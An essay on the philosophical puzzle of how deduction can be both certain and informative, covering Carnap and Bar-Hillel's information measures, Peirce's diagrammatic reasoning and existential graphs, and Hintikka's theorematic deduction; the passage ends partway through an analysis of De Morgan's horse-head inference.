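# How deduction can be both certain and informative, and what this means for reasoners who are not logically omniscient

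## The puzzle, and the ideas needed to state it

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Anyone who grants that every prime above 2 is odd, and that 101 is a prime above 2, has to grant that 101 is odd, and no later discovery can upset the step. Mathematicians prove their theorems by deduction, and what they prove often astonishes them. The American logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set these two facts side by side in 1885. Mathematics, wrote Peirce, in *On the Algebra of Logic*, draws its conclusions with necessity and yet presents "as rich and apparently unending a series of surprising discoveries as any observational science". A chemist can expect surprises, because she puts her questions to something outside her. It is less clear where a surprise could come from when the whole job is to draw out what one has already accepted.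 Earlier writers had tried to escape by denying one half of the puzzle or the other, Peirce added, without success. (His own answer was that deduction involves observing a diagram.)

In their 1934 logic textbook, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated the puzzle as a dilemma, in a passage that D'Agostino (2014) quotes in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*. An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if the conclusion does not differ from the premises. But premises cannot contain a conclusion that is also new, so no inference is both valid and useful. The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "contain", which Cohen and Nagel take for granted.

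The problem is usually called the "scandal of deduction", a name that comes from the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, a scandal of philosophy. In a 1973 passage quoted in D'Agostino and Floridi's *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2008), Hintikka declared that there was an equally disquieting scandal of deduction. A clever freshman who is told that logical truths have no factual content will ask in what sense deduction then gives new information. Hintikka thought the freshman was clearly right to expect an answer, since logic and mathematics would be pointless if deduction taught nobody anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005, revised 2022) still lists the scandal as something that philosophical accounts of information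 have yet to explain.

### Information as the exclusion of possibilities

We can give "contain" a precise meaning by treating information as the narrowing of a range of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) borrows an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. As far as he knows, two arrangements are possible before the answer and only one after it. He does not ask about the espresso, because the first answer has already ruled out every arrangement that a second could rule out.

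Philosophers generalise the waiter's arrangements into possible worlds. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, at which every sentence is either true or false. The semantic information in a sentence is the set of worlds it rules out. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked this out for small artificial languages with finitely many things and properties. In their running example, a census records three villagers as male or female and as young or old. Each villager fits one of four descriptions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 worlds. The report that one named villager is a young man and another a young woman leaves 4 worlds and excludes 60.

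To turn sets of worlds into amounts, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, started from a probability for each world before any evidence comes in. The probability Pr(P) of a sentence P is the sum over the worlds where P is true. They offered two measures:

CONT(P) = 1 − Pr(P)

INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

CONT is the share of probability that P rules out. INF measures information in bits, each of which halves the remaining probability. If the 64 census worlds are equally likely, the report about the two villagers has a CONT of 60/64 and an INF of 4 bits, one for each yes-or-no fact in it. The theory needs both measures because they add up under different conditions. The CONT of two sentences taken together is the sum of their separate CONT values when no world is ruled out by both, while their INF values sum in this way when the sentences are probabilistically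 independent.

A small example is the deduction of q from "p or q" and "not p". Since p and q may each be true or false, there are four possible worlds, which we assume are equally likely.

| p | q | "p or q" | "not p" | The premises exclude this world | The conclusion q excludes this world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | yes | no |
| true | false | true | false | yes | yes |
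| false | true | true | true | no | no |
| false | false | false | true | yes | yes |

The premises together leave one world in four, so they carry −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The conclusion, q, leaves two worlds in four, so it carries 1 bit. The premises already exclude both of the worlds that q excludes, so adding q to them contributes 0 bits.

The example generalizes to every valid inference. An inference is valid when its conclusion is true at every world where all its premises are true, so the premises exclude every world that the conclusion excludes. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the premises taken together, its INF is no greater than theirs, and adding it to the premises excludes no further worlds. A logical truth is the limiting case, since it holds at every world, has probability 1 and carries no bits.

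Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that on their theory the sentence "17 × 19 = 323" carries zero information, and that the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point carries none relative to Euclid's axioms. A contradiction, which is true in no possible situation, carries the maximum, so a mathematician who has not noticed that her axioms conflict has as much semantic information as anyone could. They granted that the arithmetical sentence might be highly informative to some people in another sense of "information". Their own measure suited an "ideal" receiver with a perfect memory, who knows all of logic and mathematics and every logical consequence of any facts he is given.

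Philosophers now call that condition logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner knows, or is certain of, every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. The ideal receiver was an informal illustration, but the standard logic of knowledge describes the same kind of reasoner, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Probability theory does too. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms must give every logical truth a credence of 1, even if nobody has proved it.

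### How hard it can be to see what follows

Real reasoners are not like this, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with carelessness. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some mechanical procedure answers every question in the class correctly after finitely many steps. Validity is decidable for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", because we can write out a table like the one above and check the rows. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", along with relations between things, and mathematicians can state most of their theories in it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every first-order inference, whether it is valid. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there is none, the search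 may run for ever, and the searcher may never be able to tell that it will.

Even decidable questions can take too long to answer in practice. A truth table for two letters has four rows, but one for 20 letters has over a million, and for 100 letters the number of rows is 31 digits long. Computer scientists usually consider a procedure practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found a polynomial-time procedure for validity in propositional logic, and most specialists conjecture that none exists.

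### Dummett's requirement

In "The Justification of Deduction" (discussed in Pinto 2001, *The Justification of Deduction*), the British philosopher Michael Dummett asked for an account of deduction that makes it both legitimate and useful. Deduction is legitimate only if anyone who recognises the premises as true has already done whatever the truth of the conclusion demands. To be useful, it must also allow that this person has not yet recognised the conclusion. Dummett saw no outright contradiction between these requirements, because accepting the premises may make it possible to recognise the conclusion before anyone does so. But he thought it was a delicate task to describe the link between premises and conclusion in a way that clearly meets both.

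One of his favourite cases was the seven bridges of Königsberg. *Usefulness of Deduction and Proof-theoretic semantics* (Onishi, 2012) presents it as an inference from "someone has crossed every bridge" to "she has crossed some bridge at least twice". Leonhard Euler's proof relies on counting the bridges at each of the city's four areas of land. A walker who passes through an area uses two bridges, one in and one out. If she crosses every bridge exactly once, any area where her walk neither begins nor ends must therefore have an even number of bridges. A walk has only one beginning and one end, so at most two areas can have an odd number, but in Königsberg all four did. Someone who knows the proof and learns that a walker crossed all seven bridges knows that she crossed one of them more than once, even without having watched for a repeat.

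Pinto argues on Dummett's behalf that the length of such a proof cannot explain why its result is surprising if each step is trivial. If no single step adds to what one knows, a hundred steps add nothing either. This argument works against steps that add nothing at all, but it leaves room for steps that each add very little. Pinto in fact takes Dummett to hold that every deduction extends knowledge, if sometimes infinitesimally. We still need to explain what this small extension consists in.

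### Four short answers

The complaint that a deduction only repeats its premises is ancient. According to *Is deduction a source of knowledge?* (Tuzet, 2021), the Italian mathematician and philosopher Giovanni Vailati traced it to the sceptic Sextus Empiricus and, in modern times, to John Stuart Mill. Mill's target was the syllogism, such as "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". He argued that nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while still in doubt about Socrates, so the syllogism begs the question as a proof. In Mill's view, the real inference happened earlier, when people generalised from the deaths they had observed, and the general premise only records that inference.

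This keeps deduction legitimate by attributing its usefulness to induction. In a lecture of 1898, Vailati accepted this for the simplest syllogisms but not for those with two general premises. Suppose that some tests show that a certain mineral always contains copper, and that different tests, on other substances, show that copper compounds turn a flame green. It follows that the mineral turns a flame green, which is a new general truth that can be reached without burning any of the mineral. Mill could rightly answer that whoever asserted the premise about copper had asserted it of this mineral too, but that person did not know that the mineral was among the cases. Mill's account seems even weaker when applied to Euler's proof, which is not a memorandum of observed walks.

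Immanuel Kant held that mathematics is synthetic, meaning that its truths go beyond what analysing their concepts could yield, although we can know them a priori, without evidence from experience. In his example, nobody finds the number 12 merely by analysing the thought of adding 7 and 5. If Kant was right, mathematics has content that the laws of logic lack. But the dilemma concerns the move from premises to conclusion. Even if Euclid's axioms are synthetic, the theorem about the medians excludes no world that the axioms allow. Kant's view bears on the puzzle only if the synthetic element enters during the proof, through something the reasoner constructs. That is a separate claim about proofs, which needs its own defence, and both Peirce and Hintikka took it up.

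In a 1945 passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote, Carl Hempel says that a mathematical theorem asserts nothing "objectively or theoretically new" compared with its postulates, though it may be "psychologically new" to people who had not noticed what they were committed to. He was right that a theorem rules out no possible worlds that its postulates allow, and that it is new only relative to someone. But "psychologically" suggests a lapse that closer attention would fix. First-order logic has no general method for deciding whether a conclusion follows, however attentive the reasoner, and two equally alert mathematicians and a computer all face that obstacle. D'Agostino extends the point to propositional logic, where he describes intractability as "undecidability in practice". What counts as new therefore depends much more on a reasoner's limited means than on their state of mind, so Hempel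 identifies the usefulness of deduction without explaining it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein attributed the problem to notation. He wrote in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that in a suitable notation we could recognise the formal properties of propositions "by mere inspection". The four-row table above is such a notation, and anybody can read off from it that q follows. But somebody had to fill in the table, and nobody could fill in one for 100 letters. Translating propositions into the notation therefore takes the work that deduction would have taken. The problem is worse for first-order logic, because a mechanical translation into a notation that showed every consequence at a glance would amount to a decision procedure, which Church and Turing proved impossible. Hintikka made a related point about measures of information. He called measures that nobody can effectively calculate "well-nigh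 absurd", because they leave people unable to find out how much information they have.

### Certainty and change

Dummett warned against offering "too strong a justification" of deduction, one on which recognising the premises already amounts to recognising the conclusion. Mathematics would then be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". D'Agostino explains the excess by distinguishing two senses in which an inference can be analytic. It is semantically analytic if, given what the logical words mean, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. It is informationally analytic if anyone who has the information that the premises are true thereby has the information that the conclusion is true. Cohen and Nagel's dilemma works only if the first kind of analyticity implies the second. That implication fails for information a person can actually use, because someone may accept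 the premises and understand every word in them, yet have no feasible way of telling that the conclusion follows.

Two questions need separate answers. The first is what makes the conclusion certain, and the second is what changes in the reasoner who draws it. The conclusion is certain because there is no possible world where the premises are true and the conclusion false, and that was so before anyone thought about the matter. On the second question, Prawitz, in *To Explain Deduction* (2017), describes Dummett's task as saying what gives a deduction its epistemic force, its power to yield knowledge. The same worlds are excluded before and after the deduction, so an answer has to refer to the reasoner as well as the worlds.

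## Peirce's answer: deduction as experiment on a diagram

A deduction that excludes no new possible worlds may still change the form in which the reasoner has her information. Peirce looked for the answer in the signs that people reason with. In 1885 he held that all deduction contains an element of observation. The reasoner constructs an icon or diagram, which is a sign whose parts are related to one another as the parts of her subject matter are. She experiments on it in her imagination, observes the result, and finds relations among the parts that she had not deliberately put in. On this view a mathematician can be surprised for much the same reason as a chemist, because both have to observe the results of their experiments.

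### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce's argument for this begins by classifying signs according to what connects each to its object. An index has a real connection with its object, as a symptom has with a disease. It asserts nothing and only directs attention, like a pointing finger. Peirce's examples of indices include the words "this" and "that", and the letters that mark the corners of a geometrical figure. A symbol, which he called a "token" in 1885, depends on a habit of mind, usually a convention, and most words are symbols. An icon stands for its object by resembling it.

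The resemblance that matters for reasoning is structural, so an icon need not look like its object. In *What is a Logical Diagram?*, the philosopher Catherine Legg gives the example of a map of New Zealand, where we can learn that Hamilton is west of Napier from the positions of their dots. The letters of the word "dollar", by contrast, are not related to one another in the way the parts of anything in the monetary system are.

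Peirce thought that a good logical notation needs all three kinds of sign. Symbols make statements general. Indices show what the statements are about, which no description can do alone, since a description might fit an imaginary world as well as the actual one. With symbols and indices, he wrote, we can express any proposition, "but it cannot be reasoned upon". Reasoning consists in observing that where certain relations hold, certain others hold too, so the notation also needs icons, which exhibit those relations.

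A simple case illustrates Peirce's idea. Suppose the letter A stands for "all M is P" and the letter B for "S is M". Someone who writes down A and B has stated both premises, but she can't find "S is P" by looking at the two letters. She has to write the premises out in full, or picture them written out, to see that M occurs in both.

### Why algebra and syllogisms count as diagrams

The written syllogism is therefore already a diagram of the relations among S, M and P. *Dimensions of Peircean diagrammaticality* (Stjernfelt, 2019) discusses a manuscript of the mid-1890s in which Peirce returned to this point. From the two lines "A loves B" and "B hates A" we conclude that A loves someone who hates A. The two lines of writing are the diagram. The B that ends the first line also begins the second, and we join the lines there. Peirce remarked that this observation is so easy that it escapes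 notice.

Peirce used "diagram" much more broadly than is usual. Cognitive scientists commonly contrast diagrams with sentences, but Hoffmann (2018), in *and therefore in a Remote Sense Abduction Rests upon Diagrammatic Reasoning*, points out that Peirce made no such distinction and counted even "Ezekiel loveth Huldah" as a diagram. The contrast is also hard to make precise. Legg tries several definitions and finds a counterexample to each. A diagram may contain words, as a labelled figure does, and it need not contain joined-up lines, since we can make one by printing the word "triangle" repeatedly along three sides. She concludes that we cannot tell what makes something a diagram from the marks alone, and have to ask how the marks relate to what they represent.

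Algebra was Peirce's main example. The formula (x + y)z = xz + yz is a pattern that we may copy with other expressions in place of the letters. We could replace it with the rule "multiplication is distributive", but nobody could apply that rule to a particular sum without turning it back into a visible pattern. Peirce thought algebra was valuable because we can discover properties by manipulating its formulas and observing the results.

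His 1885 paper contains a neat demonstration of this. Let "x → y" mean "if x is true, y is true". Peirce began with the formula x → x, and commented that it justifies no inference at all, only our continuing to hold what we already held. He then adopted a rule for swapping conditions, which allows us to pass

from x → (y → z) to y → (x → z).

Now take a case of the first formula, (x → y) → (x → y). It says only that a certain conditional implies itself. But we can also view it as a statement with two conditions, "x → y" and x, followed by the result y. Swapping the two conditions gives

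x → ((x → y) → y).

In words, if x is true, and if y is true whenever x is, then y is true. This is modus ponens, which Peirce called the most rudimentary form of reasoning. He derived it by applying a rule for rearranging conditions to a formula that seemed uninformative. To take this step, one has to notice that the second half of the formula can be split into its parts, which a reader who sees only "something implies itself" will miss.

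### A derivation in the existential graphs

Peirce came to think that algebra did not display logical relations as plainly as possible. From 1896 he developed a system of diagrams called existential graphs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* describes its simplest part, which corresponds to propositional logic. To assert a statement, we write it on a blank surface called the sheet of assertion. Writing two statements side by side asserts both. A closed curve, or cut, denies whatever is inside it. The system has no sign for "if", so to say "if P, then Q", we draw a cut around P and, inside that cut, a smaller one around Q. The whole drawing denies that P is true while Q is false.

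Five rules govern changes to the sheet:

- We may erase anything that lies inside an even number of cuts, counting zero as even.
- We may insert anything inside an odd number of cuts.
- We may copy a graph into the same area, or into an area further inside.
- We may erase a graph that could have got where it is by such copying.
- We may add or remove a pair of cuts, one directly inside the other, with nothing between them.

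In the derivation below, brackets take the place of the curves. The premises are P and "if P, then Q":

P  ( P ( Q ) )

The reasoner sees the letter P twice, once on the open sheet and once inside the outer cut. The inner P could be a copy of the outer one, so the fourth rule allows her to erase it:

P  ( ( Q ) )

Now she sees that the outer cut holds nothing except the inner cut. The two curves form a pair with nothing between them, and the fifth rule allows her to remove both:

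P  Q

Q is now on the open sheet, where writing a statement asserts it, so she can read it off as her conclusion. If she wants Q alone, she can erase P by the first rule.

By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, the reasoner gains no semantic information at either step. There are four possible worlds for P and Q, and each of the three sheets is true only at the one where both letters are true. If the worlds are equally likely, each sheet carries 2 bits, and she loses a bit if she finally erases P. However, Q moves from two cuts deep, where it only forms part of a conditional, to the open sheet. Pinto argued that a proof cannot teach anything if its single steps add nothing. Each step in this proof does add something, though very little, because it changes what the reasoner can read off the sheet without changing what the sheet excludes.

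Peirce intended the graphs for studying reasoning, not for reaching conclusions quickly. In a 1903 lecture that Hoffmann quotes, he said he wanted to break reasoning into as many steps as possible so that people could see how it is put together. A few years later, he wrote that showing the successive sheets as lantern slides would produce "a veritable moving picture of the mind in reasoning".

The marks on the sheet would prove nothing without rules for changing them, so Legg counts those rules as part of a logical diagram. Since ordinary formal proofs also have rules that force some results and forbid others, she concludes that they too are diagrammatic, and that notations differ only in how plainly they show logical relations. Stjernfelt illustrates the difference with "everybody loves somebody". In Peirce's algebra, each variable appears twice, once with its quantifier ("every" or "some")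 and once beside the verb. In the graphs, a single continuous line replaces both occurrences. The two notations yield the same theorems, but Peirce considered the graph the better icon because one line represents one individual.

### How looking could reveal a necessity

We usually learn from observation how things happen to be, and it is not obvious how we could learn from it how they must be. In a draft of *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism* (1906), Peirce raised this difficulty in an imaginary conversation with a general. The general sees no use for a diagram of thought when the thought is already present. Peirce asks why he uses maps on campaign when the country is right there, and the general admits that he sticks pins in them to follow the changing situation. Peirce replies that experiments on a diagram have the same advantage.

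But the general has a better objection. A chemist experiments on the very substance she is investigating, while a diagram has no real connection with the things it represents. Peirce replied that the chemist does not care about her particular sample, which she may throw away afterwards. She is investigating a molecular structure, and every sample of the substance has it. Someone who experiments on a diagram is investigating the form of a relation, and the diagram itself has that form. His example was the equation for a lens,

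1/F₁ + 1/F₂ = 1/F₀,

where F₁ and F₂ are the distances of two foci from the lens and F₀ is its principal focal distance. The letters in the equation stand in the same relation as the three distances. So we can experiment by making F₁ and F₂ equal. The left side becomes 2/F₁, and it follows that F₁ is twice F₀. We have learned something about lenses without touching one. Whether real lenses obey the equation is a question for optics, and only the step from the equation to its consequence is necessary.

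According to Peirce, that step follows necessarily because the reasoner created the diagram. In a lecture that Hoffmann quotes, he said that pure mathematics is certain because it deals with objects that are "the creations of our own minds". A chemist's sample may contain an unknown impurity, but in the P and Q derivation the reasoner has decided beforehand which features count. These are which letters are the same and how many cuts surround each of them. The size of the cuts and the colour of the ink make no difference, because the rules don't depend on them.

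This cannot be a complete explanation. A rule that let me erase any cut would take me from "not P" to P, even though the diagram would still be my own creation and anyone could see what the rule produced. Peirce's rules are better because, given what the signs mean, no possible world makes the sheet true before a permitted change and false after it. That property of the rules makes the conclusion certain. The reasoner uses observation to find out where the rules lead.

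The same distinction helps explain a strange claim in the 1906 drafts. In *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism*, Peirce wrote that a "necessary" conclusion is no more certain than induction becomes once experiments can be repeated without limit, with no more effort than imagining a new diagram. He said he could prove this but had space only for a sketch. It compares what we can learn by working on each kind of sign. Work on a symbol yields only a different form of thought about its object. Work on an index may yield new truths, but never a proof that they are necessary. Only the study of an icon can disclose necessary truths, and even then the result is no more infallible than the sum of a column of figures.

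The comparison with a column of figures makes sense as a point about a person's confidence in her own work. She may have misread a sign or skipped a line, and repeating the proof is a good way to find out. The comparison would be wrong as an account of what makes a conclusion follow. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Checking more cases does not prove a claim about every n, however easy each check is. Peirce needs an experiment whose outcome would be the same for every diagram of its kind, and his 1902 definition of diagrammatic reasoning includes a step to secure this.

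### Does this confuse logic with psychology?

This talk of imagining and noticing may sound like a theory of what goes on in people's heads. Psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are laws of how minds work, has the awkward consequence that a flawed argument would be valid if nobody ever noticed the flaw.

Peirce firmly rejected psychologism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that validity depends on whether the conclusion is true when the premises are, and that this has nothing to do with any mind. Odland (2025), in *Peirce the Logician*, likewise argues that Peirce was not sympathetic to psychologism, because his classification of the sciences separates logic from psychology. In 1903 Peirce complained that writers on mathematical reasoning had looked for the sequence of mental events instead of the logical sequence of the argument, though the two "need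 not be closely related". He also told a story, which Hoffmann repeats, about a very clever man who saw nothing wrong with arguing that because it is either raining or dry, and it is raining, it is dry. The argument is bad whether or not the man sees the fault.

So the objection is wrong about what Peirce thought. It also leaves out how much of his procedure can take place outside anyone's head, since the reasoner can draw the diagram on paper, where others can check each change. In a letter of 1886, Peirce suggested that a machine might solve really difficult logical problems, and he recommended using electricity. Still, the objection is right that "observation" refers to something a reasoner does. An account of why deduction is useful has to mention reasoners, but it would become psychologism only if it made validity depend on what they see.

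### From one drawing to every case

A drawn triangle has particular angles and side lengths. Someone who happens to draw an equilateral one might conclude that all triangles have equal angles. How can looking at one figure tell us about every figure?

Mathematicians in the nineteenth century had good reasons to worry about this. Bolzano and Weierstrass showed that some curves without gaps are infinitely jagged, although, as Legg explains, when we try to picture a curve without gaps, any small enough piece seems to have to be smooth and therefore have a gradient. Peano proved that a line with no width can fill an area, which also seems impossible. David Hilbert concluded that a theorem is proved only when its proof is completely independent of the diagram.

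Peirce's 1902 definition, which Hoffmann quotes, takes account of the problem. The reasoner constructs a diagram according to a general instruction, experiments on it and notes the result. Before stating her conclusion in general terms, she must assure herself that the same experiment would have the same result on any diagram constructed by that instruction. Stjernfelt adds Peirce's distinction between a token, which is the individual drawing, and the type it shares with other drawings. Explicit rules determine when one drawing may replace another, and so which features belong to the type.

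This is a good answer for the existential graphs. The derivation of Q did not depend on what P and Q mean or on how anyone drew the cuts, so a reasoner who makes only the permitted changes does not have to examine a second sheet. Geometrical figures are harder because it can be unclear which visible features we may use. Legg's short answer to how we can avoid the mistakes that worried Hilbert is "Get better diagrams", but she concedes that a full answer would need a principled account of which features represent necessary truths. Logicians have supplied one in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* describes a version of Euclidean geometry in which diagrams form a formal language, and concludes that validity is not limited to any one mode of representation. A picture without formal rules may suggest a theorem, but the critics were right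 not to count it as a proof.

A further worry is that if the reasoner needs another piece of reasoning to assure herself that her result is general, she would seem to need another diagram, and then a third to show that the second is general. Peirce's account of what he called leading principles suggests that she must at some point follow a rule without first proving that she may. Every inference relies on some principle, which we can write down as an extra premise. The inference from P and "if P, then Q" to Q, for example, relies on the principle that whatever follows from a truth is true. If we add this as a premise, we still rely on a principle to get from the longer list of premises to Q. Peirce observed that after a step or two the new principle is the same as the old one, so stating it adds nothing.

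### Has "observation" only renamed the puzzle?

Cohen and Nagel could restate their dilemma for diagrams. If the conclusion is already in the diagram, the reasoner has it before she begins. If it is not, observing the diagram cannot reveal it.

Peirce's best reply comes from his definition of an icon, written about 1895 and quoted by Stjernfelt. He says the great distinguishing property of an icon is that by observing it we can discover truths about its object other than those "which suffice to determine its construction". If someone marks twenty towns on a blank map using only their latitudes and longitudes, she fixes the distances between all 190 pairs of towns without entering any of them. She still has to measure a distance to know it. Logicians call such extra information a "free ride" when the drawing shows it without further work. In Legg's example, a cut contains A and a smaller cut,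 which contains C. We can equally read this as "if A, then C", "not both A and not C" or "not A, or C". In most notations, it takes a few lines of proof to get from one of these to another.

"In the diagram" has two meanings, as "contain" did, because a relation may hold among the parts of a diagram without anyone having noticed it. In *Diagrams and a Theory of Seeing*, Sun-Joo Shin studies the role of perception in diagrammatic reasoning using a related distinction that Jon Barwise and John Perry drew between uses of the verb "see". A person can see a man who is the mayor without seeing *that* he is the mayor, which requires recognition. Likewise, everyone who looks at the first sheet of the derivation sees a Q within two cuts, but only some people see that Q follows. The second kind of seeing is what produces knowledge. Peirce uses "observation" for both kinds and does not fully explain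 how a reasoner gets from one to the other.

Peirce's account still does more than rename deduction, because it specifies what the reasoner acts on, which changes she may make and, in the graphs, what is different after each change. Hoffmann adds that the rules determine the result of every experiment but not which experiment to perform. The reasoner has to choose the experiment, and she may not think of the right one.

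### Surprise, difficulty and ease

Shin has divided the mystery of deduction into two parts, that conclusions surprise us and that proofs are hard to find. She compares how symbolic and diagrammatic systems deal with each, and thinks the diagrams offer more clues. Peirce's theory explains the surprise fairly well, since we make a diagram to satisfy the premises and its other features come along unannounced. It has less to offer on the difficulty. In the derivation of Q there were two obvious changes to make and they worked. But the rules also allow us to insert anything at all inside an odd number of cuts, and to copy as often as we please, so there are always infinitely many permitted changes, most of them useless. (Peirce himself distinguished conclusions that need only an attentive look from those that need an addition to the diagram.)

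We also learn much less from failing to find a proof than from finding one. Suppose we start with Q and "if P, then Q" and try to obtain P, which does not follow. The only P is inside one cut, and whatever we try seems to leave it there. Legg says that by using the rules we directly experience the impossibility of proving an invalid argument. In a similar case, her reason is that graphs inside an odd number of cuts can never be removed. That is too strong, since the first step of the derivation above removed a P from inside an odd number of cuts. We can be sure that no series of changes yields P because the rules preserve truth, and in a world where Q is true and P is false, everything on our starting sheet is true. To argue this way, we have to consider the worlds the sheet describes as well as the sheet itself. For first-order logic, Church and Turing's result means that no mechanical way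 of inspecting diagrams could always determine whether a proof exists.

Psychologists have studied a separate question, whether drawings make deduction easier for people. Bauer and Johnson-Laird published experiments on diagrams and reasoning in 1993, and Sato and Mineshima have studied the effect of diagrams on syllogisms. If people who see a drawing reach more valid conclusions, or reach them faster, than people who read the same premises as sentences, then the drawing helps. That would fit Peirce's belief that some notations show logical relations better than others. But no difference between the groups, large or small, could decide whether deduction consists in observing diagrams, because the sentences are also diagrams in Peirce's sense of the word.

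## Proofs that bring in new objects

Peirce called a deduction corollarial if we can draw what the premises describe and read the conclusion off the drawing. In a theorematic deduction, we have to add something to the drawing before we can see the conclusion. Peirce described this distinction as his "first real discovery about mathematical procedure". *On Peirce's Methodology of Logic and Philosophy* (Haaparanta 2002) collects his definitions of the two terms. By these definitions, a corollary requires no construction beyond what we need to understand the statement, while a theorem requires us to imagine something more than its conditions suppose.

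Even a corollarial proof involves a diagram of some kind. In 1908, Peirce described how Euclid states a theorem in general terms and then restates it about a particular figure, such as "the triangle ABC". Euclid then gives the construction and the demonstration, and finally repeats the general statement. The move from "every triangle" to "the triangle ABC" gives the reasoner a diagram, and Peirce found a move like this in every deduction. Only theorematic deductions also need an auxiliary construction.

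### The line that Euclid adds

In Proposition 32 of the first book of the *Elements*, Euclid states that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, the angle along a straight line. Someone who looks at a triangle ABC sees three angles in different places, with no obvious way to compare their sum with two right angles.

Euclid extends the side BC beyond C to a point D. He then draws a line CE from C, parallel to the side BA and on the same side of BC as A. There are now three angles side by side at C:

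- BCA, which is an angle of the triangle;
- ACE, which equals the triangle's angle at A, because the line AC crosses the parallels BA and CE;
- ECD, which equals the triangle's angle at B, because the line BD crosses the same parallels.

These three angles make up the straight angle BCD, so they add up to two right angles, and so do the angles of the triangle.

The proof depends on the parallel CE, which appears neither in the description of the triangle nor in the conclusion about its angles. (Euclid's full statement also covers the angle ACD outside the triangle, so it mentions the extended side, but not the parallel.) Peirce wrote that a theorematic proof introduces a "foreign idea", uses it, and finally deduces a conclusion that no longer contains it. Koshkin quotes this in *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof*, along with Peirce's comment that nothing already known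 could suggest the foreign idea, although what is known must "give room for it".

In a right-angled triangle, the other two angles add up to one right angle. Anyone who already has Proposition 32 can prove this by subtracting the right angle from the total, without drawing another line. Someone starting from Euclid's axioms would need the parallel, or something equivalent. Whether a theorem is a corollary therefore depends on what we have already established, and a theorematic proof can turn later theorems into corollaries.

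The added line doesn't make the conclusion any less certain. Euclid had already proved that we can draw a parallel to a given line through a given point, so such a line exists in every possible world where his axioms hold. Adding it to the figure excludes none of those worlds. But the axioms don't specify which line to add. They also allow a line from C to the middle of AB, or a line from C at any angle we like, and most of these lines don't help with the proof.

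### Hintikka counts individuals

Most of Peirce's writing on the subject remained unpublished until the 1970s. Koshkin recounts that Hintikka had by then rediscovered a version of the distinction in his own work, and that he drew attention to Peirce's version. On Hintikka's 1980 reading, a step is theorematic when it makes us consider more individuals together than before. An "individual" here is anything the reasoning is about, such as a point, a line, a person or a horse.

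Hintikka had come to this idea through Kant. Kant thought that geometrical proofs were synthetic because they depend on constructing a figure, and Hintikka thought the essential part of a construction was introducing a new individual. Modern logic has a rule that also introduces one. It lets us infer "a is F" from "something is F", provided that the name "a" has not appeared before, so that we assume nothing else about the individual it names. Hintikka therefore called an argument synthetic if it introduces new individuals and analytic if it does not.

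This makes the idea of a foreign addition much more precise. It also fits Peirce's view, as reported by Haaparanta, that Kant missed theorematic reasoning because he had not studied the logic of relations. When a logic deals only with properties, we can usually examine things one at a time, but to reason about who is whose parent, we have to consider several individuals at once.

Hintikka counted individuals by looking at names and quantifiers. We consider an individual when we read the quantifiers "every" and "some", even though they don't name one. The depth of a sentence is the greatest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. "Everyone admires someone" has a depth of 2, because "someone" depends on "everyone". "Everyone is tall and everyone is rich" has a depth of 1, because neither quantifier is inside the other. The degree of a sentence is its depth plus the number of individuals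 it names, including those given temporary names in a proof.

### The head of a horse

The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan is associated with an inference that is obviously valid but beyond the reach of traditional syllogisms: all horses are animals, so every head of a horse is the head of an animal. Syllogisms deal with classes such as horses and animals, and have no means of handling the relation "is the head of". In modern notation, with Rxy for "x is the head of y", the inference runs from

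∀x (Horse x → Animal x)

to

∀x (∃y (Horse y ∧ Rxy) → ∃y (Animal y ∧ Rxy)).

We can prove it in seven lines:

| Line | Statement | Names | Depth | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All horses are animals (premise) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Suppose a is the head of some horse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Call the horse b: b is a horse, and a is its head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | If b is a horse, b is an animal (from 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
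| 5 | b is an animal, and a is its head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | So a is the head of some animal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Every head of a horse is the head of an animal | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The degree does not change between lines 2 and 3, although line 3 introduces the name b. The phrase "some horse" in line 2 already introduced a horse, so we have only replaced a quantifier with a name.

Whether De Morgan's inference is synthetic depends on which of Hintikka's several definitions we use. On one version, a step is synthetic if its conclusion has a higher degree than any of its premises, and a longer argument is synthetic if any of its steps is. De Morgan's inference is synthetic in this sense, since it begins with one individual and ends with two. The degree rises at line 2, where we start to consider a head as well as a horse.

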